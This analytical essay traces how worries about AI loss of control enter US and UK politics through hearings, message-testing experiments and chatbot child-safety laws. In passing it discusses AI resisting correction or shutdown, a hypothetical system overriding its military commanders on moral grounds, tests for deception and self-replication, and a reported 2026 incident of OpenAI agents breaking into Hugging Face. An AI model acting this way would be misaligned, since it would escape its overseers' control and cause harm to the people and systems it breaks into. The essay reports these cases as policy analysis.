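Counts like these cannot show what happens to an idea during a conversation. The Judiciary subcommittee's second hearing, on July 25, 2023, is a good place to see this because all three witnesses (Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) took loss of control seriously.

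The witnesses themselves put some safety concepts into political terms. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* warned of risks "up to and including human extinction", but Russell left extinction out of his spoken statement and asked instead how people could "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". He proposed a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recalls of systems that break the rules. Amodei's written testimony covered short-, medium- and long-term risks, including models that might threaten humanity. He spent his speaking time on the medium-term risks, mainly AI that could help people carry out biological attacks.

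Blumenthal called the warnings "a siren blaring". He then said that nothing focuses Congress like an election, and asked each witness about immediate threats to the one in 2024. Russell replied that AI could write disinformation tailored to a single person, and do this for a million people before lunch.

Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began his questions with "who controls this technology" and pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Russell's question was whether people could control AI at all, while Hawley's was which people would, and his use of the word "control" made the change of subject easy to miss. He had already described his "true nightmare" as AI in the hands of a few corporations that act like governments. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about scammers who clone a granddaughter's voice. Senator Marsha Blackburn described a country singer who had to refresh a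 Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

In the second round, Blumenthal brought the discussion back to the researchers' subject. He imagined a superhuman AI that decided by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether countermeasures were within reach. Later he raised Russell's idea of a kill switch, using Microsoft's term "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that the law should require them. Blumenthal then discussed accident reports like those in aviation, and recalls. As a former state attorney general, like Hawley, he knew from experience that consumers often ignore recalls, so he wanted "a cop on the AI beat". He compared the safety measures he had in mind to air bags and seat belts.

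The comparison with cars keeps more of the original safety concept than the election question did. The companies are still responsible, and legislators know how recalls and accident reports work. But it leaves out the possibility that an AI system might resist correction. A brake helps only if the system cannot disable or avoid it, and ensuring that is a large part of the problem Russell works on. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal described an AI "programmed to resist any turning off", but researchers worry that training could produce such resistance without anyone programming it.

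Accounts of the 2023 Senate hearing on regulating AI emphasize different subjects. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was meant to collect a handful of quotes, but reports that the hearing focused "a surprising amount" on existential risk. The summary in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, lists Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving overseas. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, puts Blumenthal's warning about control under the headline, but its first topic is election security. All three descriptions are defensible. The senators' offices put familiar subjects first because they were writing for a broader audience.

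### A skeptic at the forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine AI Insight Forums that were closed to the public, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The December 6, 2023 forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In a written statement for that forum, Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, defined existential harm almost exactly as Bostrom does and then attacked how people talk about it.

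Omaar criticized the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularized that spring. Omaar compared it to the fuss over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That didn't happen, and Omaar thought stopping the research would have been a mistake. The comparison is a fair warning about religious language, but one safe physics experiment is weak evidence about whether AI is safe. Omaar acknowledged this, writing that policymakers cannot know which experts are right and will have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI".

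Omaar then proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, an idea close to what a worried researcher might want. It would agree on a definition of AGI, build tests for it, take reports from whistleblowers and prepare a plan for when someone detects it. Companies would take part voluntarily.

The forum was private, so outsiders cannot follow what the senators asked next. In May 2024, the four senators who led the series, known as the Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap that they said the forums had helped to inform. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the roadmap's passage on AGI, which asks Senate committees to define the term better with experts' help, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework from that. This resembles Omaar's advice, although many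 other people advised the senators too. Worried researchers and skeptics could both support the passage because it put off the question that divided them, and it also named nobody as responsible.

### Chatbots, likenesses and destruction

By April 2026, members were raising the subject of destruction themselves. That month, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", according to a news story republished by Rep. Min's office. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should ban using AI to put someone's likeness into pornography. Burlison, whom the LessWrong post listed among those who took AGI seriously, marveled at a company's automated factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI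 firms.

Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but said the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know more about how the models work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national security concerns. The story mentions no follow-up from Crane.

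John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. He did not use the researchers' terms, but a system that overrides its commanders is a small case of what they call loss of control, even if its reasons are good. McGuire presented it as a military readiness problem. The obvious remedy for that is a more obedient model, which would not reduce the risk of misuse.

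Other members have used the researchers' terms directly. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asking Beall at a House hearing whether China, Russia or the United States itself might lose control of an advanced system and create an "independent AGI or ASI actor" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). She began with rival countries, as members of Congress usually do on this subject, but she kept the idea that nobody might control the system. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

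British peers were using this vocabulary months before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a proposal Axios reported in September in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On January 8, Lord Fairfax urged the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", according to the debate record at Parallel Parliament (2026). Another question, covered in a House of Lords Library briefing, was about how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. Its wording drew on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

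When superintelligence came up again on February 3, the government replied that its AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months, checking models against red lines that included deception and self-replication. According to Parallel Parliament, the next speaker, the Conservative Lord Ranger, welcomed a "proportionate approach" to regulation during "a global battle" before he turned to AGI. The government's answer closely matched the researchers' concerns, since a model that deceives people and copies itself would be hard to control, but tests alone do not stop a company from building a model that fails them.

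## Experiments on which messages move the public

Politicians decide what to say in a debate partly by what they expect voters to care about. Several groups have therefore tested messages about AI on the public, often to find out which ones might lead people to pressure their representatives. Two of the experiments ranked several harms. Human extinction came last in both, though a different harm came first in each. Neither experiment shows that warning about extinction has no effect.

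### Why campaigners test messages on voters

AI safety advocates used to work mostly out of public view, at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. A report by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, called this advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). Some advocates have since turned to marches, hunger strikes and publicity campaigns.

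Trippenbach and colleagues explain this change by arguing that when few voters care about a subject, lobbyists and officials largely settle it among themselves, and the technology industry has many lobbyists. If enough voters care, politicians have a reason to act against the industry's wishes. The voters don't all have to care about the same thing. Worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies eventually merged into a single cause, the environment, and Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about chatbots, jobs and misinformation could similarly combine to create "policy demand". The resulting laws might not address the risk of catastrophe.

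Party leaders have done little to create that demand. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and automation took up very little of the Facebook posts by leaders of the main parties in the United States, Germany and Italy since 2020, or of those parties' latest national programs. The researchers suspect that parties are waiting because nobody knows who will gain and who will lose, so a party cannot tell which voters to court.

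AI may never become a leading issue in its own right. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI", and disputes the common expectation that AI will soon rank with the cost of living or abortion. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 British adults and held focus groups in June 2026, concludes that AI reaches voters through the cost of living, the health service, jobs and housing. If this is right, campaigners should worry less about getting AI into politicians' speeches than about which existing issue it becomes part of, and message tests can help with that too.

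### Picking the best and worst of 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They had written 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

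The method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Fifteen rounds of four messages make 60 places for 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme 10 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times (both counts are invented), it would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,540, or about 0.2. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas some people asked to rate each message out of ten give everything an eight.

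The drawback is that the scores are only relative. Every round produces exactly one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 must average zero. Some would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 would get people to call Congress or none would. A theme that comes last is less persuasive than the other five tested, but it could still persuade many people.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, which suggests that their wording mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

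Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can lower the theme's average a lot. The mental health theme included a message about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to about zero. The existential risk messages may also have done poorly because they were clumsily written, although Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style.

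The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the results. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Responses to other themes also varied by age and politics. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although most of them are past working age and their own children are grown. Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

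The weapons theme is also about catastrophe, so people seem less put off by the size of a disaster than extinction's ranking might suggest. Australian surveys support this. In ANU's *Australians rate AI, economic crisis and disinformation as leading security threats*, more than 12,000 respondents put the weaponization of AI first among 15 threats to national security. However, they rated how serious each threat was and didn't say what they would do about it.

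The message test's four authors all work for organizations with a stake in the subject. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, one is at the agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They name no funder in their acknowledgments. They wanted to find messages that work, and as a group that worries about catastrophe, they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, which makes that finding a little more believable.

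### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab published a larger test in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. It preregistered the trial, filing its analysis plan in advance so it could not pick the most flattering analysis later.

| Harm | Score on the lab's index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
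| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental harm scored highest, at exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored the other harms relative to it. If so, the scores are not the percentages of readers who would act on each warning, though the gap between 100 and extinction's 14 is large either way.

The issue that most worried people was apparently not the one they were most willing to act on. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the lab's research found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) made the same point and inferred that autonomous weapons were therefore the issue most likely to prompt protest. That doesn't follow if worry and willingness to act differ. People can be terrified of autonomous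 weapons without knowing what to do about them, whereas a planned data center nearby has a scheduled public hearing they can attend.

Another experiment gives some support to the environmental result. The economist Abel Brodeur reports that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. By contrast, the names of famous scientists seemed to matter a great deal to the politicians ControlAI briefed, though a claim about energy use needs less expert backing than a claim about extinction.

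More than a quarter of the participants in the lab's trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure is for the whole trial, so it can't be used to tell which harm persuaded them. The news also affected answers. During the week at the peak of the scandal over sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok, written responses expressed much more anger about children's safety.

The lab studies AI safety, climate and animal rights campaigns, and its donors have included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. Preregistration limits how much an organization's sympathies can affect the analysis, but it does less to keep them from affecting how vividly the text describes each harm.

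### What political statements do

Battiston and colleagues tested what happens when a politician takes up the message, in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants first answered questions about robots, AI and employment. Some then read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing.

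The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

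| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true only of the optimistic and balanced statements. A campaigner would be more likely to use something like the pessimistic statement, which made people want the government to act and made them 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses as a reason, but did not make them more willing to sign.

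Signing probably fell partly because both of the statements that reduced it contained good news about AI, which gives people a reason to relax. Battiston and colleagues add two other explanations. The fall came mainly from the roughly 29% of the sample who had no settled view beforehand of AI's effect on work. Statements also tended to weaken the opinions people already held, so that optimists who read something gloomier moved toward the balanced petition or signed nothing. This pull toward the middle gives a party less reason to raise AI than a subject like immigration, where it can gain by giving its supporters a stronger version of what they already think.

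People over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points. The study compared many subgroups, so one could easily stand out by chance, but the result fits older Americans' strong response to messages about jobs and children in the best-worst test.

In the same experiment, about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The researchers had wanted to offer the petition link immediately, but the polling company allowed it only at the end of the survey. They also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said, not on whether they signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

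This differs sharply from Social Change Lab's figure of more than a quarter. The two petitions differed in wording, country and date, and probably in how much effort signing took. Small practical details may change the number of signatures by more than the three-point difference between messages.

The effects had also faded about two months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. Those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, so people had other news to think about. The experiment did not test repeating a message, as a campaign presumably would.

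The authors are academics, except for Battiston, whose salary comes from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, a research institute. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the work. Unlike the two groups that ranked messages, the authors were not trying to build a movement.

### Why the studies disagree about jobs

Jobs came first in the American best-worst test but well behind the environment in the British trial. In the three-country experiment, a gloomy statement about jobs produced no more signatures.

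| Study | People | Comparison | Result for jobs | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | 18 messages against one another | First of six themes | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 in Britain | Willingness to act after reading about a harm | 58, against 100 for the environment | 14 |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 in the US, Germany and Italy | A political statement against none | More demand for action, no more signing | Not tested |

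Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies tested different themes. The six American themes did not include the environment, so jobs could be the most effective of those six and still be less effective than the environment. Nobody knows how American respondents would have ranked a message about water or electricity. The British trial had no separate category for children.

The control group in the three-country experiment had already answered several questions about whether machines would take people's jobs, so the experiment measured what a politician's statement adds once people are thinking about the subject. The statement may also have had little room to shift opinion, since two-thirds of the control group already expected AI to reduce employment.

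But the studies also suggest that worrying about jobs doesn't always lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about work but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs may lead them to sign up for a course rather than act politically.

The pessimistic statement about jobs did not make readers think they were more likely to lose their own, and reading any of the statements seemed to leave people slightly more hopeful about their prospects. Battiston and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by the political economist Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers a video of an AI model doing the most common task in their own occupation. The video changed their support for policies such as a tax on automation. A legislator who wants to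 talk about AI and work might persuade more people by describing how AI affects paralegals in the district than by talking about the labor market.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of the safety movement worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all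 sound alike.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their worry about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.

The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that a few would look true by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger and meant to check the critics' hypothesis, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from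 zero. The hypothesis could still be true, but the third experiment weakens the case for it.

Even if warnings about extinction don't distract voters from AI's present harms, they could still distract legislators, whose committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at that wider debate, including the claim about political leaders, and found the case for distraction "largely unsupported". Attention to present harms had sometimes grown alongside attention to extinction, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because both may have grown as a result of AI's own growth.

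Hoes and Gilardi's results give campaigners one less reason to avoid the word "extinction". They also help explain why extinction ranks so low. Participants rated the potential impact of existential and present harms about equally, but thought existential harms were much less likely.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations for the poor performance of messages about extinction. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from research on other topics and that nobody has directly shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI risk.

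According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more firmly to what they already believe. A warning that everyone will die would trigger this defense.

The extinction headlines raised concern, whereas a strong effect should have made them backfire or at least do nothing. Hoes and Gilardi were not testing the theory, and people may feel more worried right after reading a headline and still avoid the subject later. But the examples that Trippenbach and colleagues use also fit the theory poorly. Their best case of a story that engaged the public is the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, whose family sued over his conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until coverage of AI and suicide in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*,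 a 1983 television film about nuclear war that helped to change public opinion. They argue that the threat was not abstract to viewers, who remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That may well be true, but it implies that people will pay attention to death when they can picture it.

Even educated people who know that people tend to underestimate exponential growth still do it, which could make the danger from recursive self-improvement seem remote. None of the message experiments tested for this effect. A simple test could give one group a table of doubling times and another group only the conclusion, then ask both how urgent the problem is.

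People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people's nearest reference is a film with a killer robot.

This barrier has the most relevant evidence, though it is still indirect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. In it, 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the versions about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

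The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that had not come from a news report. Readers did not need to have experienced the harm, or even to believe that it had already happened, as long as the story had a person in it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain catastrophic risk to the public. It is less helpful for explaining extinction, where it is hard to single out one victim among eight billion. The story also illustrates misuse rather than loss of control, because a nerve agent is a weapon that a human uses.

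*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of beliefs about human extinction from any cause, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people said it would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how important they thought prevention was compared with other issues.

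On this account, people are willing to think about extinction but judge other problems to be more pressing. Softer language should help if the obstacle is fear of death, but it would not persuade people who think extinction is unlikely. Campaigners would have to give them reasons to raise their estimate.

### Evidence for direct warnings

A few other results favor explaining AI risk plainly. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study in which short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation. The study had only 100 participants, and Wilson believes that a mass movement is essential to making advanced AI safe, so the result is mainly a reason to run a larger study. The signatures that ControlAI collected from British politicians are better evidence, but they come from one-to-one meetings, and half an hour with someone who can answer questions is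 very different from one line in a survey.

A direct warning may also attract fewer people but more committed ones. A best-worst test would miss that because it averages over everyone, and a movement needs some people committed enough to protest. A protest in London in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer, up from a few dozen at an earlier protest by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, but many of the marchers mentioned data centers, water and the theft of artists' work. The organizers united around the demand to slow down without trying to agree on a reason.

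The message experiments all took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So did the latest British polling, a June survey of 2,055 adults reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. In that survey, 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023, a small change for almost three years of rapid progress. The July incident gave the public a real example of AI agents escaping their limits, which could weaken the objection that loss of control is too abstract to imagine. But it had no human victim for newspapers to put on their front pages. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would be a cheap way to learn whether the incident made any difference.

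## Jobs and children as reasons to regulate AI

Jobs ranked above children in the American message test, but legislatures have done far more about children. Since 2025, California has passed two laws on chatbots and minors, and a US Senate committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. The main federal bills on AI and jobs would mostly collect information, and none of them appears to have become law.

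### Two deaths and a California law

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She claimed that it had lured him in with addictive features and that the bot had encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Steve Padilla's office.

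Padilla, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. Garcia joined him at a press conference and testified at several hearings. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose case later drove a surge of searches for "AI regulation", died that April, after the bill was introduced. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Strict liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

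Setzer's death helped make the case for the bill, and Raine's became widely known just before the final votes. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine's death. In September the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate passed it 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. They must also remind minors that they are talking to a machine and take steps to keep sexual content away from them. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243*.

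Despite the lopsided votes, two groups that campaign on child safety wanted stricter rules. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support because of what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported. A rival bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure that the bots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed it hours after he signed a chatbot law.

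He returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 1119, which is named after Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to liability if they fail to act. Operators must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it. Raine's mother held a photograph of him at the signing event. OpenAI supported the law while fighting lawsuits like hers.

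OpenAI's support doesn't necessarily mean the law is weak, but companies have worked hard to shape the details of such laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Companies can also accept session limits for teenagers much more easily than limits on which models they may build.

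### The lawsuits

Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT coached him, but OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defense that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

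At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated so that they could share evidence and settle common legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still in court in December.

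Legislators acted before the courts had decided what caused these deaths. They rarely need that kind of proof, because a warning label or a crisis referral seems worth having even if a chatbot was only one of several causes.

### The federal bill to bar AI companions for minors

Garcia and the Raine family gave their accounts to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Six weeks later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act at a press conference attended by bereaved parents, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual content from minors or produce it for them.

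The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while parents watched. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The law firm Covington later noted that the bill was awaiting action by the full Senate, and it seems not to have advanced since. In November, senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure already attached to the Senate's version is a different one, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, that would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

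The GUARD Act also competes with other bills. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a chatbot bill in June 2026, and Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another in July. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that these would clash with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". Almost every senator wants to protect children from chatbots, but they haven't agreed on which bill should do it.

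Civil liberties and privacy groups object to the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose (2026), who works at the same think tank as Omaar, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and warns against moral panic. Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy age checks and bans that already failed on social media, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards.

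### Why the argument about children spreads

Setzer and Raine were identifiable victims whose parents could testify about losing their sons. A legislator can repeat their stories without understanding how a language model works. No one can give similar testimony about harm from recursive self-improvement.

Protecting children from AI also attracts support from both parties. By December 2025, the GUARD Act's cosponsors included conservatives such as Tom Cotton and Mike Lee and liberals such as Chris Murphy and Peter Welch, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office. Republicans can support the bill as a way to defend families and Democrats as a way to protect consumers, without having to take a position on how powerful AI will become.

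Existing law may matter even more because a legislator or prosecutor can reuse it. Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue when the systems harm them. Parents can already sue the maker of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from his office, Hawley asked why AI should be "treated any differently." Online safety law is another model, including Britain's Online Safety Act and American cases against social media companies. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children.

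That October, eight state attorneys general, most of them Republicans, sued OpenAI with arguments much like those against Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share long identical passages and accuse the company of making false claims about safety, encouraging dependence and collecting children's data without proper consent.

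Framed politically, the problem is that chatbots harm minors. The cause is that chatbots are designed to keep minors talking and are released without enough testing. The responsible party is the company that sells the chatbot, and the remedies are age limits, warnings, crisis procedures and lawsuits.

This framing keeps a useful part of the safety argument, which is that developers release systems whose behavior they cannot reliably predict and should have to check them first. California's requirement to assess a chatbot's risks before release applies that principle to a small set of dangers. But the framing barely addresses models that companies use internally, and it doesn't address models that resist correction at all.

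Product liability can extend the argument beyond chatbots. The attorneys general also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Hawley similarly called AI agents "a product" and said their makers should be responsible if they crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

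An agent that breaks into a hospital without instructions has escaped its operators' control, which is close to what the researchers worry about. But a lawsuit compensates people only after the harm, and in the worst case the researchers describe, nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

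### The 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws

Concern for children had already helped to protect state AI laws on other subjects. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would hold back American companies.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had complained at the 2023 hearing about Spotify's treatment of women in country music, had a particular reason to object to the moratorium because her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. She first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort in the Senate. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses, as long as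 they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

She abandoned the deal a day later. She said the provision could allow big technology companies to "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who worked with her, pointed to state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

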